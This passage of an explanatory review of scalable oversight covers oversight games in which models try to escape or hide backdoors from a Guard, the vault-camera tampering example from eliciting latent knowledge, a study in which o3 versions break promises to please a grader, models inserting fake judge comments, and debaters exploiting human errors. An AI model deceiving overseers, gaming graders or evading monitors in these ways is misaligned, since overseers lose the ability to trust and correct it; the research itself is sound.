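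This depends on choosing the specialist at random. If a hospital sent most puzzling patients to the cardiologist, the estimate would depend mainly on how often the model wrongly diagnosed heart disease. A model that was especially prone to that mistake would look less accurate than it is, and one that rarely made it would look more accurate.

Each "no" also carries less information than a correct answer. To be as precise as n correct answers, the estimate needs

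(1 + (K − 2)/A) × n

complementary labels. With four options and a model that is right 70% of the time, that is nearly four times as many. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it is 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on benchmarks with known answers. On one set of exam questions, GPT-5-nano scored 78.0% according to the full answer key. Estimates from 300 complementary labels averaged 77.0% but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 points across three runs. Combining 300 correct answers with K − 1 times as many complementary labels gave estimates that averaged 78.0%, with a standard deviation under 2 points. On abstracts of medical papers, complementary labels alone gave 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from correct answers. The method did badly on a small set of Japanese financial reports that the model had to sort into 16 industries, where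 complementary labels gave 10.8% and correct answers gave 19.4%.

The estimates can also guide development. Yin and colleagues used programs to search for good AI agent designs, scoring each design with complementary labels instead of correct answers. The resulting agents beat a range of hand-designed methods on science questions, mathematics and the medical abstracts.

No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers made the complementary labels from the answer keys, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't test how reliable specialists such as cardiologists would be. Small mistakes by specialists would matter because the formula multiplies them. In the example with four fields, if specialists failed to recognize 8% of the illnesses in their field, about 2.6% of the complementary labels would rule out the correct answer, and a perfect model would appear to be right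 only 92% of the time. Yin and colleagues also list unsure specialists and overlapping fields as problems to deal with, and suggest using existing methods for learning from noisy labels.

Even so, this is one of the clearest cases of useful grounded input from someone who can't do the task. The cardiologist never sees the model's answer, so it can't mislead her, and she is competent to answer the question she is asked. She provides a score for the model over many cases. But for an individual patient, her "no" leaves three possible fields, and the model may still have chosen the wrong one.

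### Authority over values

Models may one day be better than cardiologists even at recognizing heart disease. But Jain and colleagues argue that models can't surpass people at judging human preferences, where people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI. They add that an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.

Taken literally, this claim seems too strong. People misjudge what they want when tired or rushed, and they change their minds when someone rewords the question. In a later discussion of the paper, its authors agreed that "accuracy" might be the wrong word. They meant that something is a human value only if people hold it, and that an action matches human values only if people would endorse it under good conditions. People are therefore the source of information about their values, even if that information is hard to get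 from them.

Being human also doesn't make someone an authority on other people's preferences. In one part of Shi and colleagues' data, raters had to say which of two chatbot replies another person had preferred. That person's choice was the correct answer, and the raters could get it wrong just as a model could.

A critic of the paper accepted that people are the source but denied that anyone must keep asking them. The critic argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI good at predicting physical systems could predict the committee's verdict and act on it. If the prediction were accurate, the members wouldn't need to meet. Real meetings might even be worse than predicted ones, since an AI could manipulate the people in the room.

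The authors argued that someone would have to keep comparing the predictions with what people actually say to know whether they were accurate, because values change and the AI might change too. An AI that understood its situation could also predict honestly during tests and dishonestly afterwards. The authors conceded that people could be asked much less often once an AI's predictions had proved accurate in such a comparison.

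Both sides have a point, because predicting a decision isn't the same as having the right to make it. A man's wife may know what he will order in a restaurant before he opens the menu, and she could usually order for him. But if she orders the fish and he says he wants the lamb, her prediction was wrong, however good her record. A developer could likewise use predicted verdicts for most decisions and still follow the real verdict whenever the two differ. The critic's argument means that people have to be consulted much less often, but their real verdicts are still needed to test the predictions.

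The critic also doubted that there is a single correct verdict to predict. People's conclusions depend on what they have read recently and how someone frames the arguments, and it isn't obvious that their considered opinions should always outrank their first reactions. The critic would therefore have an AI learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. The paper instead proposes improving the input, with more deliberation and a wider range of people, and having the AI draft rules from people's answers for people to criticize. These approaches could work together, but neither settles whose view should count when people still disagree after careful discussion. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, treats "plural and contested values" as a bottleneck in human supervision, separate from biased judgment and lack of expertise.

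People's authority over their own values also doesn't extend to the facts that a decision depends on. Suppose a town has to decide whether to build a bypass. Its residents are the authority on how much they care about quiet streets compared with passing trade for the shops. They aren't the authority on how many cars the bypass would divert, and they have no way to check. If an AI planner tells them half when the true figure is a tenth, they may vote for a road they would otherwise have rejected, even though their preferences were sound.

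## How does oversight hold up as the gap widens?

Most of the experiments so far paired one supervisor with one system at one moment. To find out what happens as systems improve, researchers have to vary the gap in ability and measure how quickly oversight gets worse. Supervisors can also fall behind on volume, because AI systems produce more work every month and the number of people who can check it grows much more slowly.

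### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between two language models. One model, Houdini, tries to get away with something, and the other, the Guard, tries to catch it. As in chess, each player has an Elo rating, and the difference between the ratings gives the chance of winning:

Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

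Here G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's. If the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If Houdini's is 400 points higher, the odds are 10 to 1 against the Guard, which wins about 9.1% of games. At 800 points, the odds are 100 to 1.

Each model has one rating as Guard, another as Houdini, and a third for general ability. The third comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. Engels and colleagues expect a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and go flat again once the model plays perfectly.

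They first tried this on a counting game. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16. Once a model discovers this strategy, greater capability doesn't improve its play.

They then used four games that are closer to oversight:

| Game | What the Guard must do | As general ability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
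|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one killer hidden among the villagers | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis stay roughly level | 9.4% |

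The gap of 400 is in general ability, so the gap in skill at a particular game may not be 400 points. The percentages are extrapolated from lines fitted to the results, because the models' general ratings ran only from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, and nobody has observed a gap of 400. The figure for debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a Guard that plays at random in the other games almost never wins.

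The capability gap doesn't explain all of the low figures. In the wargames, weak models escaped about as often as strong ones, so the 9.4% figure probably has more to do with how hard the game is for any Guard than with the gap. On backdoor code, the more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working flaw when a more capable model had written it.

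### Chains of overseers

The estimates in the table already account for help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the probabilities for each step.

Suppose skill in both roles rises by one point for each point of general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. If the Guard oversees a Houdini 400 points above it, the advantage and the gap cancel out, and the Guard wins 50% of the time. If the Guard instead oversees a model halfway between them, which then oversees the Houdini, the gap at each step is 200 points and the overseer keeps a 200-point lead. Each step then succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 0.76², or 58%, of the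 time. With four steps, the chance that all of them succeed falls to 52%, because the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

| Gap in general ability | Success in one step | Success with the best chain |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 58% (2 steps) |
| 800 | 9% | 33% (4 steps) |
| 1,600 | 0.1% | 11% (8 steps) |

Nested oversight greatly slows the decline in this example, but the success rate still falls by about two fifths for every 400 points added to the gap. Nesting also helps only if Guards have an advantage over Houdinis of equal ability. If they were evenly matched, oversight across a gap of 400 points would succeed 9.1% of the time in one step and 5.8% in two. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in this case.

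Their experiments tested only single steps, so the chain is still theory. Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps fail independently, but two Guards from the same developer may well miss the same trick. The chain also relies on treating a model as a trustworthy overseer once it has passed its own check. The Houdinis were ordinary models instructed to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might behave differently.

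Even a reliable chain of oversight becomes more likely to fail as the number of rounds grows. Engels and colleagues point out that if each round fails with probability p, the chance that none has failed halves every log(1/2) / log(1 − p) rounds. That is about seven rounds if the risk of failure per round is 10%, and about 69 if it is 1%.

### What the ratings leave out

In all four games, the Guard's success depends on its own intelligence. The most important thing missing from the games is human input that doesn't have to be clever to be useful, such as a specification that a machine can check.

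Freivalds' test for matrix products has a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error after 20 rounds, which corresponds to a lead of 2,400 Elo points for the checker. The checker keeps that lead however capable the computer that did the multiplication, as long as it makes its random choices after the computer has given its answer. Greater capability therefore doesn't make the computer any better at cheating. The framework allows for this, since skill can level off, but the estimates for the four games assume that it never does. Those estimates apply to a supervisor who has to outwit the system, and would be far too pessimistic for one with a test the system can't get around.

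A person can also help a monitor that is already capable enough for its task by telling it what to compare. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as monitors on a task that a 20-line program could do perfectly. When the violation was as plain as the researchers could make it, the models averaged 60.9%. The more capable models did not do detectably better, though nine models are too few to reveal a small difference. When told what to compare, the models could make the comparison almost without error. Supplying the procedure cut the shortfall from a perfect score from 39.1 to 16.2 points, and the researchers don't know what causes the rest. A person can specify which two things should match without being a better monitor than the model.

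A single rating for general ability also hides how much the gap varies between tasks. The evaluation group METR added open-ended work to its tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap was closing, since models such as Claude Opus 5.5 went from clearly below METR's bar for designing evaluations to borderline above it within a year. Still, the same person could be a much weaker supervisor for a model's code and a stronger one for its research ideas.

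### The cost of each action

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris says he thinks the more common problem will be an AI whose every action a person could understand with enough time, but which takes too many actions for anyone to study each one that long. He argues that discussions of oversight wrongly concentrate on AIs whose actions nobody could ever understand. Some actions may be too subtle to understand even with a project's entire budget, but he expects much of the danger to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people, and no project will spend its entire budget on one action anyway.

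Suppose five reviewers can each do 30 hours of careful reading a week, 150 hours in all. If a reviewer needs 45 minutes to understand a code change properly, together they can review 200 changes a week.

| Changes per week | Share the team can read properly | Time per change if they look at everything |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 45 minutes |
| 2,000 | 10% | 4.5 minutes |
| 20,000 | 1% | 27 seconds |

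Suppose 20 of the 2,000 changes made each week contain a serious fault, and a proper reading always finds it. If the team reads 200 changes chosen at random, it will find about two of the faults. If it skims everything and a skim catches one fault in five, it will find four. If an AI ranks the changes by risk and 15 of the 20 faults are among the 200 it ranks highest, the team will find 15 by reading those 200, in the same number of hours. Shlegeris sees the main purpose of scalable oversight as getting better oversight for each hour of human time.

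The ranking also leaves the other five faulty changes unread, and a system that learned the ranking criteria could keep all its faults out of the top 200. The team can guard against this by reserving some of its time for changes chosen at random, as the organizer did with the conference schedule.

In this example, skimming everything finds far fewer faults than carefully reading the 200 changes the AI ranks as riskiest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. Past a certain point, sending her more actions lets more dangerous ones through, because she starts approving them without thinking. The paper acknowledges that this result follows directly from its assumption that she tires, not from measurements of real reviewers.

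Even when there is enough review, it can also be too slow. Agents that have to wait two days for approval will be much less useful, and a developer will be tempted to let them proceed without it. Training is more flexible. Shlegeris suggests that if very capable models learn more from each example, developers may do best with far fewer judgments of much higher quality. The team could then give a model 200 judgments that took 45 minutes each instead of 2,000 that took 4.5 minutes each.

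The actions are getting bigger as well as more numerous. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that would take such a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post that reanalysed METR's data, found that the lengths could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If the length doubles every 3.6 months, an error of that size equals only about four months of progress.

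If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a 40-hour task needs four hours of review, and the team of five can review 37 a week. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, tasks will be ten times as long after a year. Each would then need 40 hours of review, and the team could review fewer than four a week. A faster way to check, such as a formal proof or a good set of tests, would increase that number much more than hiring a sixth reviewer.

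### What reviewers did when output grew

The best evidence on review capacity comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The company was also growing, so total pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

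| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI or other automated tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 changes before the push, there were about 310 at the end. On that scale, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number without one quadrupled from about 61 to 245. The number of reviewers also grew by half, so each commented on roughly as many changes as before. Reviewers were still paying attention, but they had a fairly fixed amount to give.

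The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measure doesn't capture unnoticed defects or code that will be hard to maintain.

Public software projects show much the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines 224 organizations that develop AI in the open. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes with such signs. Reviewers were writing roughly as many comments as before, but across about three times as much code. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, so a developer who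 counted only reviews would have missed the decline.

Other changes get no human attention. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large collection from the code-hosting site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviews that occurred. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made jointly by people and AI also closed without an explicit review.

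AI-written code doesn't seem to be quicker for people to review, either. At the company He and colleagues studied, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance than similar changes by the same developers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code, though He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds.

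Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI could produce more output than humans can oversee long before that output is too difficult for experts. They propose that independent auditors choose pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If those people can't, the developer would have to hold back any system that depends on that work. As with the 200 careful judgments, a few demanding checks may be more useful than thousands of quick approvals.

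### A threshold or a gradual decline?

The evidence so far suggests that oversight weakens gradually as the gap widens. In the Elo formula, each extra point of Houdini's skill slightly lowers the Guard's chances, and no particular gap makes the Guard useless. As the volume of work grows, the share that people can read carefully shrinks in proportion. Neither of the large studies of code review found a point at which reviewing collapsed.

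A developer may still face a threshold, because she has to decide how reliable the Guard must be. By the Elo formula, a Guard needs a lead of about 380 points to win 90% of the time and about 800 to win 99%. If she requires 99%, the Guard stops being good enough while it is still well ahead. A Guard that wins only one game in 11 can still be worth having if it costs little, but its approval doesn't prove that a system is safe.

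Supervisors do seem to need a minimum level of ability, below which they can't do their own part of the work, like the model judges that gained nothing from a critic whose claims they didn't properly check. That minimum depends on what the supervisor has to do, not directly on how far ahead the system is.

Oversight could still fail suddenly at some larger gap. The models in the Elo study covered a narrow range and are now old, and the studies of code review measured how much attention people paid but not how many faults they missed. Oversight could also fail suddenly if a system learned which changes nobody reads. Developers can test for this directly through oversight red-teaming, a proposal described by Bodkin and colleagues in which a company directs an AI to sabotage the company's research and sees whether the usual checks catch the sabotage. If the company repeated this with each new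 model, at the volume of work its reviewers normally face, it would learn whether the share of sabotage they catch is falling gradually or has dropped suddenly.

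## What happens when the human input is wrong?

A supervisor who contributes only a test result, a quotation or a verdict on one small point can still get it wrong. The harm depends less on how often she is wrong than on whether her mistakes follow a pattern. Someone who presses the wrong key while labelling a photograph makes a random error, and the next person to label it will probably get it right. People make systematic errors predictably on certain kinds of question, so the next person will probably make the same mistake.

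### Noise and pattern

Neural networks can learn from labels that are mostly wrong, as long as the errors are random. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one in a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network trained on the mixture still recognized more than 90% of new digits. The random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, so among 101 images of a 3, about 11 were labelled 3 and about 10 were labelled as each other digit. The correct label was therefore still the most common, even though nearly nine tenths of the labels were wrong.

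Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove a general version. Suppose there are K possible labels, and each label is wrong with probability p, with all the wrong ones equally likely. The right label then appears with probability 1 − p and each wrong one with probability p/(K − 1). The right label is the most common as long as

p < (K − 1)/K,

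which is 90% for ten digits. Below that limit, certain networks become as accurate as any classifier could be, given enough data. They may need a lot of it, since Rolnick and colleagues found that the training set has to grow with the number of bad labels per good one.

The proof covers only errors that are spread evenly. In much of Europe, people write the digit 1 with a long upstroke, and Americans often read it as a 7. If American labellers mark every such 1 as a 7, the network learns to do the same, because the right label never appears on that kind of image. Even if these images are only 1% of the collection, correct labels on the other 99% don't help. A 1% error rate concentrated on these images therefore harms the network's reading of them more than an evenly spread 89% error rate did.

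Asking more people can make a systematic error worse. Suppose 25 people answer a question independently and the majority decides. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 98% of the time. But if 70% of people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a majority of 25 gets that question wrong 98% of the time.

When some labels are wrong, a network that reads digits can only learn the errors as if they were true of digits, while a more capable model could instead learn about the labellers, including the mistakes they make.

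### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tape a picture of the diamond over the lens, and the video would look as good as if the diamond were safe.

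A camera image normally counts as an observation, and so as grounded input. But here the AI can tamper with the camera, so what the owner sees may depend on the system she is overseeing. She could install more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from her own security system is in an unstable position.

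The developers would rather ask the AI. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief tapes a picture of the diamond over the lens, it must in some sense have worked out what the thief did. So they add a second part to the model, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

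Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator finds what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words. For example, if the AI keeps track of what is at every point in the room, this reporter checks which point has the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
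|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | "There" | "There" |
| A thief carries it off in full view | It is gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| In training, a thief leaves a fake that fools the labeller | It is there | "Gone" | "There" |
| After training, a thief tapes a picture over the lens | It is there | "Gone" | "There" |

Training scores the reporter on how well its answers match the labeller's. Both reporters match her in the first two rows, but in the third the direct translator loses points for answering correctly. If fakes fool the labellers in 20 of 10,000 training cases, a perfect direct translator scores 99.8% and a perfect human simulator scores 100%. Random labelling errors would not give the simulator this advantage, because neither reporter can predict them.

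Even perfect labels would not distinguish the two reporters, which would get the same score in training and differ only afterward. The developers would get whichever one was easier for the network to learn. Christiano and colleagues regard this as the more fundamental obstacle, because imitating a person may be simpler than translating the AI's way of representing the world into human terms.

They are more hopeful about the labelling errors. Developers could penalize an answer only when people are confident that another is clearly better, and could train an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be mistaken. If a handful of labels decides which reporter emerges, those labels have an unusually large influence, so developers may be able to find and recheck them. Needing fewer labels also helps, because a reporter that needs 10,000 labels can tolerate any error rate well below one in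 10,000, while one that needs a billion leaves almost no room for error.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another idea, which uses two situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But an answer can depend on what is happening and still be false. For example, a reporter might answer "gone" whenever the vault is warm, even if the diamond is still there.

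### What scores alone can't guarantee

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the argument about the vault into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the AI considers most likely. An honest AI can therefore be wrong, but one that is capable enough and has enough information will also be truthful. Developers might hope to make an AI honest by rewarding correct answers.

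In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI learns to judge whether programs are correct from a human engineer's verdicts. They prove that if the engineer makes mistakes during training that are regular enough to learn, every AI that gets the best possible score however conditions change will predict her verdict rather than the program's correctness. If she makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder programs, training may still produce an AI that predicts her verdict.

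The second theorem shows what may happen, without giving a probability. It applies to training methods that score AIs only on behaviour and treat all those with the best possible score as equally good. It might not apply to a method that examined a model's internal workings or favoured honest models for some other reason. No real model gets the best possible score under every change of conditions, so the theorems show only that good scores can't guarantee honesty.

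### Raters as a target

The experiment by Wen and colleagues on raters short of time, published in 2024, seemed to show training exploit people's mistakes. Apart from accepting more wrong answers, the raters became less accurate overall:

| Task | Raters' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
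| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Each reading question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin.

The raters' way of checking programs was also easy to predict. In a pilot study, they tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers' reward, based on two easy tests, predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than the program's correctness did (0.49).

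These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, report major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claims. They say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that their evidence isn't comprehensive. The bugs don't affect the finding that raters try only a few simple tests, but the increases in error after RLHF are no longer good evidence of how ordinary RLHF affects raters.

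In 2017, a simulated robot hand that learned from people's approval was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. More recently, a model that Kenton and colleagues trained to get approval from a weaker AI judge learned to insert fake judge comments into its solutions.

Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing a model for moving too far from its behaviour before RLHF. In a 2020 experiment on summaries, people preferred the results when the model had moved a little, but liked them less as it moved further, even though the reward model's score kept rising. Optimists also note that language models get most of their ability from predicting text and need only a little reward training, unlike the robot hand, which learned everything from reward. Pessimists reply that the text contains much about how to fool people,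 so a language model has learned some of this before reward training begins. The summary experiment gives the optimists some support, but developers have since used much more reinforcement learning.

### Siding with the grader

In training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model that tries to please the grader is hard to tell from one that tries to do the task, because both do the same thing whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told them apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, did the work with OpenAI.

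They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and research papers. The documents for one copy said that the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy said the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, defines the grader gap as

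how often the first copy writes comprehensions − how often the second copy does.

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Reading so much about comprehensions might make both copies use them more often, but that would leave the gap unchanged.

The researchers put the preferences in documents because a capable model may recognize that a preference stated in its instructions is a test. When they put the preferences in the instructions instead, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote the code that users preferred.

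Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average across 14 coding tests. The gap between other pairs, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In an honesty test, the model promised a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found it could not finish the task without it.

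| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded. A developer who tested it only under those conditions would have concluded that training had improved the model.

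The gap is more informative than the individual percentages. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, probably because they discussed honesty so much. The upward trend was stronger on some coding tests than on others. Nobody released these versions to the public. But the method gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. For example, an open OpenAI model's average gap rose from 33 to 86 points after another group trained it to cheat on tests.

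Siding with the grader poses a similar danger to simulating a human, though the two aren't quite the same and the grader in this study need not have been a person. A model that is trying to please its grader, rather than do the task, has a reason to look for cases in which the grader is wrong. Correcting such a model may also teach it only that the grader's judgment has changed.

### Finding the one wrong answer

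Debate gives a system another reason to look for people's mistakes. In the debate tree with 59,049 small questions, people who answer 99.9% of them correctly still get about 59 wrong.

If the debaters reached a leaf at random, the judge would be wrong once in a thousand debates. But a dishonest debater can win by using just one of the 59 statements that people misjudge. When Alice makes a true claim and supports it with true statements, a dishonest Bob can steer the debate to one that people wrongly reject. A dishonest Alice can arrange her argument so that its only false leaf is one that people wrongly accept. Even if Bob finds the flaw and points to it, the judge will side with Alice.

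Making people more careful helps slowly. If errors are independent, the chance that a tree of this size contains none is (1 − p)⁵⁹⁰⁴⁹, where p is the chance of error on each question:

| How often people are wrong | Expected wrong answers | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 59 | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.06 | 94% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.006 | 99.4% |

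To exploit human errors, a debater also has to know where they are. Over thousands of training debates, it can learn which kinds of question people systematically get wrong. Purely random errors, such as lapses in a judge's attention, are of little use to it because they can't be predicted.

### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

In 2025, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a way to make debate tolerate some of these errors. They assume that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. Their method lets Bob overwrite that share of the human answers.

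Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule R that marks some questions. Whenever the debate would use the human answer to a marked question, Bob can replace it with any answer he likes. The rule must satisfy

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε,

where R(x) = 1 means that question x is marked, and x comes from some agreed distribution of questions, written μ.

Suppose Alice makes a false claim that would succeed only because people get certain questions wrong. Those questions make up at most a fraction ε of the total, so Bob can mark exactly those and supply the right answers, and Alice loses.

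The drawback is that Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so he can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's argument is a chain in which every answer has to be yes, he can break it by changing one. If it only needs a majority of 21 answers to be yes, and people answer yes to all of them, he can change ten and she still wins eleven to ten. Hilton and Irving conclude that with unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives errors on any share ε of the questions.

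In practice, Bob can't write down a rule that covers every possible question. One proposal is to freeze a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and ask it whether to overwrite each answer as the question comes up. Cliff returns to the same frozen state every time, so it can't change its plan to suit the debate. The developers can also ask Cliff about a random sample of questions from μ to check that it doesn't mark too many answers for overwriting. However, Cliff would have to plan a lot in advance, and the proposal doesn't settle how to avoid this.

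### Which questions, and how many errors?

A more basic difficulty is choosing μ. People might answer 99.9% of the questions they ordinarily face correctly, but debate changes which questions they face. Suppose nearly all their errors occur on questions where a word changes meaning halfway through an argument. Debaters who learn this may end half their debates on such questions.

If μ is the distribution of ordinary questions, those awkward ones make up a tiny share of it, so Bob can overwrite nearly all of them and defeat many true claims as well as false ones. If μ is the distribution of questions that come up in debates, Bob can overwrite only 0.1% of them, but people may be wrong on far more than 0.1%. Developers can at least find out which questions the trained debaters ask, but they may not know the ordinary distribution at all.

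One reader gave an example in which an oracle replaces the human. The oracle can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny share of the answers about all possible programs, so Bob can overwrite all the relevant ones. Alice then loses even when she is right, unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

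Something similar could happen in a review of research on caffeine. Fewer than one in a thousand ordinary questions are about caffeine, so Bob might be able to overwrite every human answer about it. Restricting μ to questions about caffeine would prevent this, but the developers would then need to know how often people are wrong about caffeine in particular.

The same reader asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. The authors replied that more resources can sometimes produce better answers. A developer could give a team of experts plenty of time to answer a sample of the questions, then see how often ordinary judges disagree with the experts. This would miss any mistakes the experts share with the judges.

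Their other suggestion is to raise ε until debate stops producing useful answers and then lower it a little. They admit that this "isn't amazing". It shows developers how many errors they can guard against while still getting useful answers, but people may make more errors than that. It would still be better than running the original protocol, which offers no protection against even a single well-placed error.

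### Research that reviewers can't score

Relying on human judgment is especially risky in alignment research, because a mistake there can lead a developer to trust a dangerous system. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to make the next generation of agents safe. People and agents combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next agent is to secretly pursue its own goals. If that likelihood is low enough, the developer puts the agent to work on its successor.

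Some tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Others are fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, like deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but people may be systematically wrong about others, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model shows about a much larger one. Researchers can't avoid such judgments, because they can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much they can learn from them.

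Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why reviewers may find an AI's mistakes harder to catch than a human researcher's. Training favours work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under examination that it is being tested. Some of the agents' arguments may use concepts that people can't follow. Finally, agents that share training data and a network may repeat one another's mistakes, so a second agent's agreement is weaker evidence that the work is correct than a second person's would be.

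Shared mistakes can ruin an assessment even when people have checked each piece of research with care. Suppose each of ten studies has a 30% chance of clearing an agent that is in fact dangerous. If the studies fail independently, the chance that all ten clear it is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

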